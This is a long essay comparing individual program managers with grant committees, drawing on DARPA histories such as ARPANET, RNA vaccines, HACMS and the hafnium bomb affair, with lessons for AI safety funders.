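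Malenko and colleagues built a model to see when the rule makes sense. Each partner can judge a different aspect of a startup, such as its team or its market, and the startup's value is the sum of these aspects and some that nobody can see. Suppose three aspects add up to 9, an extraordinary total. If each follows a standard bell curve, centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, three 3s are about 500 billion times as likely as one 9 and two 0s. But suppose the values are "heavy-tailed," meaning that huge ones are rare but not extremely rare. If the likelihood of a value *x* is proportional to 1/(1 + *x*)², one 9 and two 0s are about 40 times as likely as three 3s. Similarly, an insurer's disastrous year often comes from one enormous claim.

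When returns are heavy-tailed, a superb startup will probably look mediocre to most of the partners, so a majority vote will tend to reject it. In an example from Malenko and colleagues with five partners and 25 investments, the chance that at least one investment returned ten times its cost or more was 55.7% under the champions rule, 20.2% under majority rule and 15% if all five had to agree.

These figures would support hits-based giving if the value of AI safety grants is heavy-tailed, which many grantmakers believe. But they don't show that one person should decide alone. All five partners look at every startup, and any of them can say yes. A lone program manager has no such colleagues, so if the manager can't see what makes a proposal exceptional, nobody else can approve it.

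The closer equivalent is a group of people with separate budgets who consider the same applicants. Acquisition Talk's *Why DoD needs more uncorrelated experiments* (2021) argues for this approach in military technology. The Pentagon already has a long list of projects it would like to fund, but the same process and decision makers produced the list, so extra money would mostly buy more of the same. Yerger points out that separate deciders can duplicate each other's work or work toward different goals. DARPA guards against this by hiring people who share its outlook, but the more alike they are, the less an applicant gains from being able to ask several of them.

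### Other reasons to trust an individual

An individual may also try harder. Matt Clancy, host of the podcast New Things Under the Sun, observes in *Can taste beat peer review?* that reviewers are often anonymous and have little reason to work hard at a prediction, while grantmakers have their reputations at stake. Some people may have an unusual talent for spotting good research, as some do for forecasting. And if most people dislike risk, a funder could look for the few who don't and put them in charge.

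Economics journals provide some evidence of such talent. Clancy describes a study by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna of nearly 30,000 submissions to four journals. When two papers had similar reviews and the editor rejected one and invited the other author to revise, the second paper usually collected more citations later. The journal's prestige explained no more than half the gap. But the editors had read the reviews, so this is better evidence for a good judge with reviewers' advice than for a good judge alone.

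It is less certain that individuals will take more risks when they get the chance. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) examines what happens when an organization requires fewer votes to approve an investment. Each member becomes less willing to vote yes, so the new rule may not have the intended effect. People may well be more careful when their own vote is enough to spend the money.

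Something similar may have happened at the NSF. From 1990 to 2006 it let program managers spend up to 5% of their budgets on small grants for risky research without outside review. According to Clancy, a 2001 study found that they had spent about 0.6%. An AI safety funder that wants bold grants may have to ask its grantmakers for them as well as allow them.

### The case for committees

The simplest argument for a committee is that mistakes cancel out. If each reviewer's score is typically off by one point, and their errors are unrelated, the average of five scores is typically off by only 0.45 points, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of reviewers. In practice, reviewers from one discipline share blind spots. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of five is typically off by 0.77 points, and adding more reviewers can't bring that below 0.71.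 The average is still more accurate than one typical reviewer.

Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024), in *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, simulated individual and group decisions in an organization that can afford only some of the projects on offer. Judges estimated a project's quality less accurately the further its field was from their own. Relying on one individual was almost always worse than combining several opinions. It was better only when the organization employed the right expert for each project and knew who that was.

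DARPA tries to meet this condition by hiring a specialist and funding a program in that person's area. It doesn't always succeed. Jackel, for example, had no direct experience of robotics when he arrived. A foundation employee who handles technical research, policy work and fellowships in the same month will have the right expertise for only some of them.

Böttcher and Klingebiel also found that when money was tight, majority voting did badly and averaging did better, but the best method was often to have each judge rank the projects and then add up the ranks. For the two proposals above, this method changes the winner from A to B, because two of the three reviewers put B ahead of A. The example is therefore a good argument against averaging scores, but a funder can fix that problem without getting rid of the committee.

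The two models lead to different conclusions about the lone enthusiast because they rest on different assumptions about why people disagree. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model, the judges are all estimating the same thing, so a single very high score is probably a mistake, and a funder that always followed the highest score would fund the most overrated proposals. In Malenko and colleagues' model, each partner knows something the others don't, so a single very high score may be the most useful information available. A funder can often find out which situation it is in by reading the reviewers' comments, as some program directors at ARPA-E report doing. The two 5s for proposal B shouldn't count for much if its critic has found an error in the mathematics, but they should if the critic merely finds the idea strange.

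A committee that decides by majority vote is also harder to capture than a single judge. Suppose each of five judges independently has a 5% chance of wanting to push through a weak proposal for private reasons, such as helping a friend. The risk is 5% if one judge decides alone, and about 0.1% if the proposal needs three of the five votes. But if any one of the five can approve it, the risk rises to 23%. The champions rule has the same weakness in Malenko and colleagues' model. When partners have pet projects, the rule can do more harm than good, and an ordinary vote becomes the better choice even though it misses some of the best investments. This is a reasonable concern in a small field where grantmakers and applicants know each other well.

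### Why results are a poor test of a manager

Giving one person the decision should at least make it clear who to blame. But when successes are rare, a good manager's record usually looks the same as a bad one's.

Reinhardt, quoted in Marginal Revolution, estimates that 5 to 10 of every 100 DARPA programs produce transformative research. At the midpoint of 7.5%, a manager who runs two programs has about a 14% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.925 × 0.925). That chance is 10% at the low end of Reinhardt's range and 19% at the high end. Even a manager with eight programs, as Elliott had, would have a 54% chance of no successes at the midpoint rate.

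Suppose half of all managers succeed 7.5% of the time and the other half succeed 15% of the time. If a manager runs two programs and both fail, the chance that this person is one of the better managers falls only from 50% to 46%. DARPA would need to see about 35 failures in a row to be 95% sure that a manager was one of the weaker ones, which would take 18 terms at two programs each.

The 7.5% is very uncertain. Ranka gives the same range as Reinhardt but defines success differently, counting programs that meet their goals and pass into use. Elliott told Statecraft that "very few programs fully fail," because even those that miss their goals often advance the field. A program manager quoted by DARPA joked, "If you don't invent the internet, you get a B." The success rate might be far below 5% by the joke's standard and above 90% by Elliott's. The calculation also treats a manager's two programs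 as independent. If one mistaken belief could make both fail, even more managers would leave without a success.

An agency that dismissed everyone without a success would therefore lose most of its good managers and keep some lucky ones. AI safety grantmakers may be easier to judge because they usually make many smaller grants, but only if someone can tell which grants succeeded. With 50 grants each and the same 7.5% success rate, 98% of grantmakers would have at least one success.

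Another way to get more evidence is to test managers' predictions. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology), Adam Russell suggests that ARPA agencies record how likely managers think their programs are to succeed, and study the failures afterward. An agency could also record predictions about milestones. If a manager gave probabilities for 40 milestones, the agency could check their judgment 40 times instead of twice.

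Without some measure like this, little holds a program manager to account. Azoulay and colleagues note that a failed program need not affect the manager's next job, although the technical community remembers which managers were good. Venture capitalists have a stronger incentive to choose well because they keep part of the profits, which DARPA managers and foundation program officers do not.

### The argument over term limits

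DARPA believes short terms are probably the most important reason it has kept innovating. One benefit is urgency. Mike Walker, a program manager, called the time limit "the heart of the whole thing," because it pushes people to build a prototype without waiting for it to be perfect.

Short terms are also supposed to make managers braver. Justin Sanchez, who ran DARPA's biology office, said that people who can be fired only for messing up will do just enough not to mess up. DARPA's managers can't spend a career there, so they have less reason to play safe. But they need another job afterward. Azoulay and colleagues call the post a stepping stone, and name former managers who went on to run universities and government agencies. Some managers may hope to work for the organizations they are funding. Short terms may therefore change whom managers want to impress more than they reduce career worries.

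The third benefit is new ideas. About a quarter of DARPA's managers leave each year, and their replacements may try things that failed before. For years, engineers had wanted to hide aircraft from radar, and this became practical in the 1970s, thanks partly to new radar-absorbing materials and computers that could keep oddly shaped planes stable. A manager who remembered the earlier failures might have refused to try again.

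However, turnover also destroys useful knowledge. DARPA's *Our Research*, an introduction to its archive of old programs, warns that the people who ran them may no longer be available to answer questions. The Learning Agency's *Lessons on ARPA Failures*, which collects experts' opinions, treats repeating old mistakes as a straightforward kind of failure. DARPA replies that old knowledge can be wrong or out of date. That is true, but an agency that forgets outdated lessons will also forget sound ones. With a good record of why stealth had failed, a newcomer would have known what to wait for, so keeping better records seems safer than forgetting.

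Slow work is another problem. Windham says DARPA handles it with "multigenerational programs," in which a promising three- to five-year program leads to another. This works well if the first few years produce something promising, but much less well for a question that takes ten years to yield any result. A manager who will be in the job for only four years has little reason to start on such a question.

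Finally, programs lose the people who designed them. An ARPA-E program director who takes 18 months to design a program, and then starts three-year projects, has only 18 months left on the contract. Unless the agency renews it, someone else will manage the second half of those projects. The National Academies' *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005) presents newcomers' willingness to redirect their predecessors' work as a strength of DARPA. This helps when the work is going badly and its designer is too attached to stop it. But a disputed idea like proposal B may have survived only because one manager believed in it, and the next manager may agree with the critic.

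Nobody knows how these advantages and disadvantages balance. Azoulay and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the ARPA agencies could find out fairly easily by giving program directors terms of different lengths and comparing the results.

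## The successes credited to program managers

Nobody has run that experiment, so people who admire DARPA's model mostly argue from its successes. Three are especially relevant: the computer network that grew into the internet, early funding for RNA vaccines, and a drone that expert hackers failed to take over. Accounts of each success focus on one or two named people, but in every case other people had to approve the work or had already done much of it.

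### Licklider's office and the ARPANET

In 1962 Jack Ruina hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist fascinated by computers, to run research on military command and control. The Pentagon wanted to help commanders handle information better, but Licklider wanted computers that people could use directly and that could communicate with one another. At the time, most users handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for the results. Licklider's vision would have done badly on the Heilmeier questions because, as Yerger points out, it was only loosely connected to the military's problem and came with no specific goals or roadmap.

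Licklider's main decisions were which researchers and centers to fund. He funded a few centers, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Tech, and left much of the detail to researchers he trusted. MIT's Project MAC, which let many people use one computer at once, began in 1963 with a $2 million grant from his office. That year he also wrote a memo to his grantees, whom he jokingly called the "Intergalactic Computer Network," about how their machines might share programs and data. He left in 1964 without having built a network.

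Robert Taylor, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1966, got a computer network started. He had three terminals, each connected to a different computer with its own commands, and thought one terminal should be enough. He took the idea to Charles Herzfeld, the agency's director, and by his own account came out twenty minutes later with $1 million from another program's budget. Pentagon lectures by Licklider, the office's first director, had won Herzfeld over to this kind of computing years before, so the idea was hardly new to him, though people often tell this story to show how fast the agency could move.

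Taylor asked Lawrence Roberts of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to design the network. Roberts, who had already linked two distant computers in an experiment, turned him down. Taylor then had Herzfeld remind the laboratory's director how much of the laboratory's money came from ARPA, and Roberts soon agreed. Several grantees disliked the plan because they didn't want strangers using their machines, but Roberts went ahead. The first message traveled from UCLA to the Stanford Research Institute in October 1969.

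Yerger calls Licklider a program manager, but Licklider and Taylor each ran the office. Roberts had the job closest to a modern program manager's, and he arrived after Herzfeld had approved the money.

Something like the ARPANET would probably have appeared without ARPA. The network relied on packet switching, which breaks messages into small blocks that travel separately. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had each worked out the idea before Roberts settled on his design, and Davies's group built a small network. ARPA funded a much larger one early on. It is harder to guess whether telephone companies would have produced anything as open to outsiders' inventions.

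The results took decades to appear. The ARPANET adopted the internet's common rules in 1983, and the last restrictions on commercial traffic ended in 1995, 33 years after Ruina hired Licklider. Licklider held the job for two years, so nobody could have judged him by those results while he was in it.

### RNA vaccines

In 2010 Dan Wattendorf, a clinical geneticist and DARPA program manager, asked DARPA's director, Regina Dugan, and her deputy, Kaigham Gabriel, what would happen if a new disease brought the world to a halt and nobody could wait years for a vaccine. He thought RNA vaccines might shorten the wait. An RNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making a piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognize it. According to Dugan and Gabriel's *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs* (2022), many scientists said there was no evidence the idea would work. Wattendorf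 replied that there was no evidence it wouldn't, and that if it did, it would someday matter. Dugan and Gabriel approved the program.

Wattendorf told Tim Hwang, for the IFP think tank study *Progress Deferred*, that most of the industry experts he consulted were skeptical. Hwang thinks their skepticism was reasonable given what people knew: DNA vaccines had disappointed, Merck's HIV vaccine had failed in human trials in 2007, and RNA falls apart easily.

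Wattendorf's reply would justify funding almost any untested idea, so it can't have been much help in choosing this one. Better evidence had existed since 2005, when Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically modified RNA could enter a cell without setting off a harmful immune reaction. Leading journals rejected their paper as an incremental improvement, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned down proposals for the work. These rejections were a failure of peer review, and they support the case for individual discretion more than anything Wattendorf said in his pitch.

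Sources disagree on when the program started. Dugan and Gabriel give 2010, DARPA's *Adept/P3* gives 2011, and DARPA's *ADEPT:PROTECT* gives 2012. There were probably two overlapping efforts. In Splinter's *DARPA thinks it has a solution to Ebola*, a profile apparently from 2015, Wattendorf says he is four years into the vaccine work and two years into a second project. The second project skipped the vaccine and gave the body instructions for making antibodies directly.

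Moderna's well-known grant belonged to the second project. In October 2013 Moderna (2013) announced an award of up to $24.6 million over as many as five years, after a $0.7 million seedling award that March. The money was for antibody-producing drugs, which the company contrasted with vaccines. The first animal tests took until 2016, and primate studies followed in 2017 and 2018. Moderna paid for a safety trial of an antibody treatment in 22 volunteers and reported the results in 2019. DARPA says its investment led that year to the first human trial of an RNA vaccine. This seems to be wrong, because CureVac, a German company also funded by DARPA, began testing an RNA rabies vaccine in people in 2013.

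CureVac received more of the early vaccine money. DARPA co-funded a $33.1 million project between CureVac and the drug company Sanofi Pasteur, according to Bionity. A 2014 notice titled DARPA's *Autonomous Diagnostics to Enable Prevention and Therapeutics* records a further $2.8 million and lists Wattendorf as the contact. CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine was only 48% effective in its main trial, and the company withdrew it in 2021.

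Wattendorf hedged by also funding DNA methods. He told Splinter that the main obstacles were institutional, because antibody, vaccine and Ebola specialists seldom worked together. He recruited specialists from all three fields and got doctors at Emory University to supply blood from four Ebola survivors. Alan Schmaljohn, a virologist, objected that people in the field had thought of most of the "new" ideas long before, and that other groups had been trying similar things since 1996. He may well have been right, but an old idea can still need someone to bring the specialists together and pay them.

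### How much of the vaccine was DARPA's doing?

Dugan and Gabriel write that nobody at the NIH, a large drug company or a venture capital firm made the pivotal decisions and investments. The spending records make this hard to accept. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, traced government money back to 1985 and found $337 million before the pandemic:

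| US funder before 2020 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA, which funds defenses against health emergencies | $148 million | 44% |
| NIH | $116 million | 35% |
| Department of Defense, through DARPA | $72 million | 21% |

The NIH figure counts only the 34 grants most directly related to the vaccines and excludes another 603 indirectly related grants, worth $5.9 billion. Lalani and colleagues identify four inventions that the vaccines needed, and DARPA contributed mainly to the last, getting RNA vaccines to work in people. The fatty particles that carry the RNA came largely from Canadian research, the modified RNA from Karikó and Weissman, and the design of the viral protein from work led by an NIH scientist.

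DARPA funded Moderna in 2013, three years before BARDA awarded the company $148 million for a Zika vaccine in 2016. But AstraZeneca also put $240 million into Moderna in 2013, about ten times DARPA's award, so the company would probably have survived without DARPA. DARPA may have had more influence on Moderna's direction. In 2013 Moderna's first priorities were cancer and rare diseases, and it described infectious disease as a new area for its technology. It started working on vaccines that same year, which suggests that DARPA caused the change but doesn't prove it.

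BioNTech, another German company, is the closest comparison. Lalani and colleagues list CureVac and Moderna, but not BioNTech, as the companies that DARPA funded. Yet in December 2020, US regulators authorized BioNTech's vaccine, developed with Pfizer, a week before Moderna's. So without Wattendorf, the world would very likely still have had an RNA vaccine, but perhaps from one supplier instead of two. Many more people could have died as a result, since both companies struggled to make enough doses. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's $18 billion emergency vaccine program, also did far more than any early grant to get the vaccines made quickly.

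DARPA has a stronger claim to the antibody treatments. A follow-on program, begun in 2017, aimed to produce antibodies against any virus within 60 days of receiving a survivor's blood. Four teams dropped their plans in early 2020 and turned to COVID-19, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in VUMC's *How a secretive Pentagon agency seeded the ground*. One of them, AbCellera in Vancouver, found an antibody that Eli Lilly had in human trials by June. Regulators authorized it in November, before any vaccine, although new variants made it ineffective on its own within months. Nextgov's *DARPA's Pandemic Prevention Platform* (2021) credits Wattendorf, his successors Matthew Hepburn and Amy Jenkins, and Geoffrey Ling, who had headed their office.

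### A drone that resisted hackers

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) began in 2012 under Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist from Tufts University. Researchers had recently shown that they could take control of an ordinary car by hacking its computers, and military vehicles had similar weaknesses. Programmers usually look for such flaws by testing, which can miss some. Fisher's program relied on formal methods, in which researchers prove mathematically that software has certain properties, such as never letting one component write to another's memory. ARIA has since used the program as a model for work on AI safety.

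DARPA gave a team of professional hackers an off-the-shelf quadcopter, and they took it over easily. Researchers then rebuilt its software, and the hackers could not get in, even with the source code. The program later tested Little Bird, a Boeing unmanned helicopter. The hackers started with control of one noncritical part of its computer system and had six weeks to reach the rest. They could crash the part they already controlled, but they couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight.

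HACMS is better evidence that a technology worked than either of the other histories, because the hackers attacked the same kind of quadcopter before and after. It is not better evidence that Fisher chose more wisely than a committee would have. The program also had an important head start from a proof that an Australian laboratory finished in 2009 for seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs separated. Without Fisher, formal methods would have continued to improve, but researchers would probably have put less effort into getting a whole aircraft to fly using the results.

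The program went from approval to a successful demonstration in only a few years, but wide use has taken much longer. The seL4 proof covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years, and most software still has no comparable proof. Even a correct proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify, and it assumes that the hardware works as described.

### Where program ideas come from

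In these three histories, the program manager was most clearly the main source of the program in HACMS. Cheney and Van Atta looked for the origins of nine other DARPA programs and found a similar mixture. Six of them show the range:

| Program | Where the idea came from | What the program manager did |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth aircraft | A Pentagon official | Collected designs from companies and helped compare them |
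| Assault Breaker, for striking tanks from a distance | A high-level study and an office director | Contributed one of the main technical ideas |
| The drone that led to Predator | An outside inventor | Declined to pursue it |
| The software assistant that led to Siri | DARPA's director and an office director | Joined after the proposals had arrived, then ran the program |
| Topological data analysis | A Stanford mathematician | Paid for a first test, then recruited a colleague to build the program |
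| Prosthetic arms | The manager, a military doctor, with the director's encouragement | Created and ran the program |

The drone is the hardest success to credit to a manager's judgment. In 1978 Abraham Karem briefed a program manager on an unmanned aircraft that could stay up for days, and the manager turned it down. Robert Fossum, then DARPA's director, had heard the presentation, overruled the manager and paid for the work from his own office's funds. Karem's Amber drone flew in 1986, but the Navy had other priorities and his company went bankrupt. The design survived under a new owner and became Predator, which the military first used in Bosnia in the mid-1990s. The champions rule would similarly let a second person with money rescue an idea that the first had rejected.

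DARPA initially left Lockheed, the eventual winner, out of the stealth program when it asked other manufacturers for designs. Lockheed was not then known for that type of aircraft and had to request permission to take part without pay. Heilmeier, then the director, agreed. He also refused to build a prototype without the Air Force's support. The Pentagon's head of research got that support by promising not to take the money from the F-16 fighter, a deal that a program manager could not have made alone.

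Cheney and Van Atta found that several of their interviewees thought their own program was an exception to DARPA's usual way of working, and concluded that "atypical programs are common." This is a good reason to doubt any simple account of the agency, including one in which directors have all the ideas. Cheney and Van Atta warn that they chose programs they could easily find out about, sometimes because they knew the people involved, and that they often relied on a single interview. Many of their cases also come from periods when Congress or Tony Tether had unusual influence, so the study may understate how often managers start programs.

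### Why success stories are weak evidence

A historian who starts from famous inventions can't learn how often the same behavior by managers failed. Suppose DARPA runs 100 programs, and in 40 of them the manager ignores what most experts say. Four of those 40 succeed, as do 6 of the other 60. The success rate is 10% in both groups, so ignoring the experts made no difference. But a book about only the ten successes would include four managers who ignored the experts and succeeded, and readers could wrongly conclude that ignoring the experts helped.

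These stories don't compare what the DARPA manager achieved with what someone else would have achieved with the same money. Moderna and the ARPANET each have a rough substitute for that comparison, because BioNTech and Davies were doing similar work at about the same time without DARPA's money. Getting a useful technology two years earlier can still be worth a great deal, but it is worth much less than the whole invention, which these stories tend to credit to the manager.

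Dugan and Gabriel complain that history turns breakthroughs into stories about lone heroes, but their own account credits Wattendorf's vision and the courage of the two directors who backed him. Such stories are hard to avoid because a meeting between three people is easier to tell as a story than 34 NIH grants.

Patent records might correct such stories, but they can be incomplete too. According to Health Policy Watch, the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International found that none of Moderna's 126 US patents mentioned DARPA's funding, although the group thought the grants had probably supported the company's early technology. Anyone relying on patents alone to trace the funding would give DARPA too little credit.

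### Yerger's objections, and a reply

Yerger, an economist at George Mason University, accepts that DARPA is valuable but doubts it is a good model. He is answering people such as the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who want much more of government to work like DARPA.

His main objection is that an agency's freedom doesn't last. Taxpayers want to know how it spends their money, established contractors want its business, and the armed services want help with whatever war they are fighting. Congress used to give the agency lump sums and now demands a yearly budget describing each program. New presidents tend to bring in new directors. Salaries have also become a problem. Yerger cites an estimate that an experienced engineer could earn about 20% more outside the agency in the 1960s, and can now earn at least twice as much at a large technology company.

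Yerger also worries that when DARPA relies on a single manager's expertise in a subject, nobody else at the agency is well placed to notice that manager's mistakes. He thinks DARPA's shift toward teams led by established companies has moved power from the managers to a few large firms, which the managers now depend on for information.

Finally, he doubts that the model can grow. DARPA may escape interference partly because it is small and out of the way, which would not be true of a government full of DARPAs. For historical support he relies on Reinhardt's count of pre-1972 successes, but he cautions that the urgency of the Cold War, rather than the agency's greater freedom in those years, may have caused them.

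The RNA program is the best evidence against the claim that DARPA has lost its freedom over time. Dugan and Gabriel don't mention Yerger, and they have a reason to present the program favorably, since they now run Wellcome Leap, a health funder modeled on DARPA. But Wattendorf made his pitch 38 years after the supposed end of the agency's best period. He had to satisfy two directors, and Moderna describes a rigorous scientific review before its award. He still got money for an idea that most of the experts he asked thought would fail. This suggests that a manager can fund an unusual idea even under considerable oversight.

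The program also shows a weakness in Reinhardt's count, which he published in June 2020, six months before regulators authorized the first RNA vaccine. Adding this success would still leave the earlier period with a large lead, but the count is unreliable for recent years.

Some of Yerger's objections matter less for AI safety than for government. A private foundation doesn't answer to Congress, and nobody is proposing to run the whole state the way an AI safety funder is run. His worry about relying on single experts probably matters more. Karikó and Weissman's field survived the NIH's rejections because DARPA, the Gates Foundation, BARDA and private investors could each decide separately to fund RNA research. In AI safety, one foundation is by far the largest funder, so an applicant its grantmaker wrongly rejects may have few other funders to ask.

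## Programs that failed or were shut down from outside

A funder can also be wrong about the ideas it accepts. If DARPA takes big risks, many of its programs should fall short, so a failure alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Paying $1 for a 1-in-100 chance of $1,000 is a good bet that usually loses, but buying the same ticket once anyone can look up that it lost is an avoidable error. Whether a failed program was an avoidable error depends on what the manager could have known at the time.

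The amount of money lost is a poor guide to whether a failure was avoidable. DARPA spent almost $2 billion on a failed attempt to develop a space plane that would fly at 25 times the speed of sound, according to the book blog Mal Warwick on Books. The clearest avoidable error described here cost a tiny fraction of that.

### The hafnium bomb

Some atomic nuclei, called isomers, can hold extra energy for a long time before releasing it as gamma rays. One isomer of the metal hafnium takes 31 years to release half of its energy. Per gram, it stores more than any chemical explosive, though less than the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon. If someone could make it release the energy all at once, a very small bomb could be very powerful.

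In 1998 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, put a speck of this hafnium on an upside-down Styrofoam cup and aimed a secondhand dental X-ray machine at it. His students had bought the machine for $1,500, according to Weinberger's *Scary Things Come in Small Packages* (2004). Collins announced that the X-rays had made the hafnium release its energy faster. The effect was a few percent more gamma rays at two energies, according to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004). For the result to be right, hafnium would have to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than nuclear theory predicts.

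Peter Zimmerman, who was about to become chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was skeptical when he heard officials promoting hafnium weapons. But he also remembered that an admiral had turned away the physicist Enrico Fermi in 1939, when Fermi tried to interest the Navy in nuclear fission. So he asked for a review by JASON, a group of leading scientists who advise the government, as he recalls in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*.

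In July 1999 JASON called the experiment "inconclusive, at best." It also concluded that hafnium would make a poor weapon even if X-rays could trigger it, because the bomb would blow itself apart and scatter radioactive material before releasing much of its energy. The review lasted one day, and Weinberger reports that Collins never spoke to the group, although Physics Today says two of his coauthors did. JASON recommended that someone repeat the experiment with proper equipment.

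Physicists from three national laboratories tested Collins's result at Argonne, near Chicago, with an X-ray source about 100,000 times as intense as his. They found nothing. Collins objected that aluminum in their target had blocked the low-energy X-rays that mattered, so in 2002 they repeated the test with a redesigned target and again found nothing. That year the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research center, reviewed hundreds of papers on the subject. It supported more basic research on isomers but warned against rushing toward a weapon, and it concluded that Collins's original paper "should not have passed peer review." The Pentagon official who had commissioned the study agreed to leave the subject to universities.

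Martin Stickley, who joined DARPA as a program manager in 2002, started a hafnium program anyway. He had supported some of Collins's collaborators earlier, while managing Air Force research in Europe. One of his slides showed a hafnium hand grenade five inches across, with about a seventh of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and Zimmerman wondered how anyone could throw it far enough to survive. DARPA awarded about $7 million in contracts, mostly to people associated with the 1998 experiment, and planned to spend another $30 million in 2004 and 2005.

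DARPA also asked a 12-member panel how to produce the hafnium. The Pentagon's first estimate was more than $1 billion a gram, and some panel members thought the facilities would cost $30–50 billion. One member, William Herrmannsfeldt of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, searched Google for "hafnium" and soon found the failed replication and the two critical reviews. He begged Ehsan Khan, who helped run the panel, to invite the Argonne physicists. By Herrmannsfeldt's account, Khan said that would be "too disruptive." Collins, however, was allowed to address the panel and told it the Argonne work had no merit.

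Herrmannsfeldt also worked out what would follow if Collins were right. By Collins's own figures, only about one in 600 of the relevant X-ray absorptions set off a hafnium nucleus, so it would take about 16 units of X-ray energy to release 2.45 units from the hafnium. That would make it a poor power source. A bomb would need each release to set off others, which he calculated was impossible. In August 2003 he, four other panel members and ten outside experts asked DARPA for an independent review of the evidence before it did any more work on applications.

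Dan Wattendorf also went against most experts on RNA vaccines, but he could say there was no evidence that they wouldn't work. In Stickley's case, other physicists had already looked for the hafnium effect twice with much better equipment and hadn't found it. Suppose Stickley had initially given Collins a 1% chance of being right, and thought the second Argonne experiment had a 5% chance of missing a real effect. Its result should have cut the 1% to about 1 in 2,000. Someone might still pay for one more careful experiment at those odds, given how valuable the effect would be, but it was much too early to plan a factory.

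Stickley did not respond to Weinberger, and DARPA turned down her requests to interview him, so most of what is known about his reasoning comes from people who disagreed with him. Tony Tether, then the director, defended the program in writing, arguing that countries of the former Soviet Union were interested in isomer weapons and that an enemy who had one could cause enormous destruction. DARPA's usual defense, that it takes high risks for high payoffs, also applies. The program was cheap by military standards. Ivan Oelrich, a physicist who knew the research, said the Defense Department was spending about $16,000 a second, which would use up $7 million in just over seven minutes. Oelrich still thought that "there have to be some standards," and that hafnium didn't meet any.

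Sharon Weinberger, who wrote a book about the affair, writes in *Scary Things That Don't Exist* (2008) that it was reasonable for DARPA to explore the military uses of hafnium at first, even over some scientists' objections. She criticizes DARPA for paying only researchers from the original experiment and no independent group. One of those researchers, Pat McDaniel, got results that sometimes exceeded Collins's and sometimes showed nothing, and he didn't publish them. Leaving out independent researchers was an easy mistake to avoid, because a manager can back an unpopular idea and still give the first part of the money to someone who expects it to fail.

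DARPA was slow to correct itself. Tether had ended DARPA's long sponsorship of JASON in 2002, so the scientists who had already looked into the question no longer worked for him. DARPA did sponsor a review of the experiments, and the reviewers expressed grave doubts. According to Herrmannsfeldt, two prominent weapons scientists telephoned Tether in February 2004. DARPA then postponed production and cut the $30 million to $7 million, according to Weinberger, or roughly in half, according to Physics Today. It said it would first try to convince most nuclear physicists that the effect was real.

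Congress then ended the program. The American Institute of Physics's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004) reports that in June 2004, committees in both houses recommended giving it no money. The House committee pointed out that distinguished scientists had failed to replicate the result. Some work continued because the Energy Department paid for another experiment. Zimmerman writes that its results never appeared, though Khan privately called it a success. By 2006, DARPA's director was telling the hafnium researchers to publish in a peer-reviewed journal if they wanted more money, according to Weinberger's *Superbomb* (2006).

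### Strategic Computing

The Strategic Computing Initiative was a much bigger program, and a more reasonable one. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on top of its usual computing budget to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. The main account is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history and promised them full access to its records, but never gave it, and withdrew its funding before they had finished. They got more and better documents from the garages, attics and basements of former employees than from DARPA. Their book is therefore less complete than an archive-based history should be, but its conclusions did not need DARPA's approval.

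Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought of the program as a pyramid. Better chips would make better computers possible, the computers would run better AI software, and military uses would follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for specific products, so he promised three: a vehicle that could drive itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan. Cooper also warned Congress that Japan was about to overtake the United States in AI, although he and Kahn had visited Japan and privately thought it was far behind.

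The three products depended on breakthroughs that other teams were supposed to make in the meantime. If a product needed four such advances, each with a 70% chance of arriving on time, the chance of getting all four would be only 24%. Managers who judged each advance separately could therefore overestimate the product's chances even if they were right about every advance.

In a Pentagon advisory report of December 1984, two eminent engineers doubted that AI was ready for the uses DARPA had promised. Frederick Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett was president of MITRE, a research organization that works for the military. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody could solve yet. He recommended more work on powerful microcomputers, which the program had missed and which turned out to be important.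 But the warnings were deep inside a mostly favorable report, and DARPA had already started the program.

Brooks and Everett gave an informed opinion, and many AI researchers disagreed with them. Nobody had run an experiment like the one at Argonne to settle the matter. Strategic Computing therefore looks much more like a lost bet than the hafnium program does.

In May 1985 the vehicle, an eight-ton machine that the defense company Martin Marietta had built near Denver, drove itself about a kilometer in under 18 minutes. That was a record for such vehicles, though slower than a person walks. Shadows, road repairs and dirt on the pavement confused its cameras, and another public demonstration was only six months away. To pass it, the engineers used software that ran fast enough but assumed the road was flat. The vehicle was also supposed to let university researchers test new ideas, but the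 engineers were too busy preparing for demonstrations to help much with that.

Ronald Ohlander, the program manager for AI, responded by backing a plan for Carnegie Mellon University to build its own robot van, on which researchers could try risky ideas without embarrassing anyone. This was a good use of discretion. The episode also shows a drawback of active management, since DARPA's milestones had pushed Martin Marietta toward whatever would pass the next test. An AI safety funder could have the same problem if it paid for higher scores on a particular test of model behavior.

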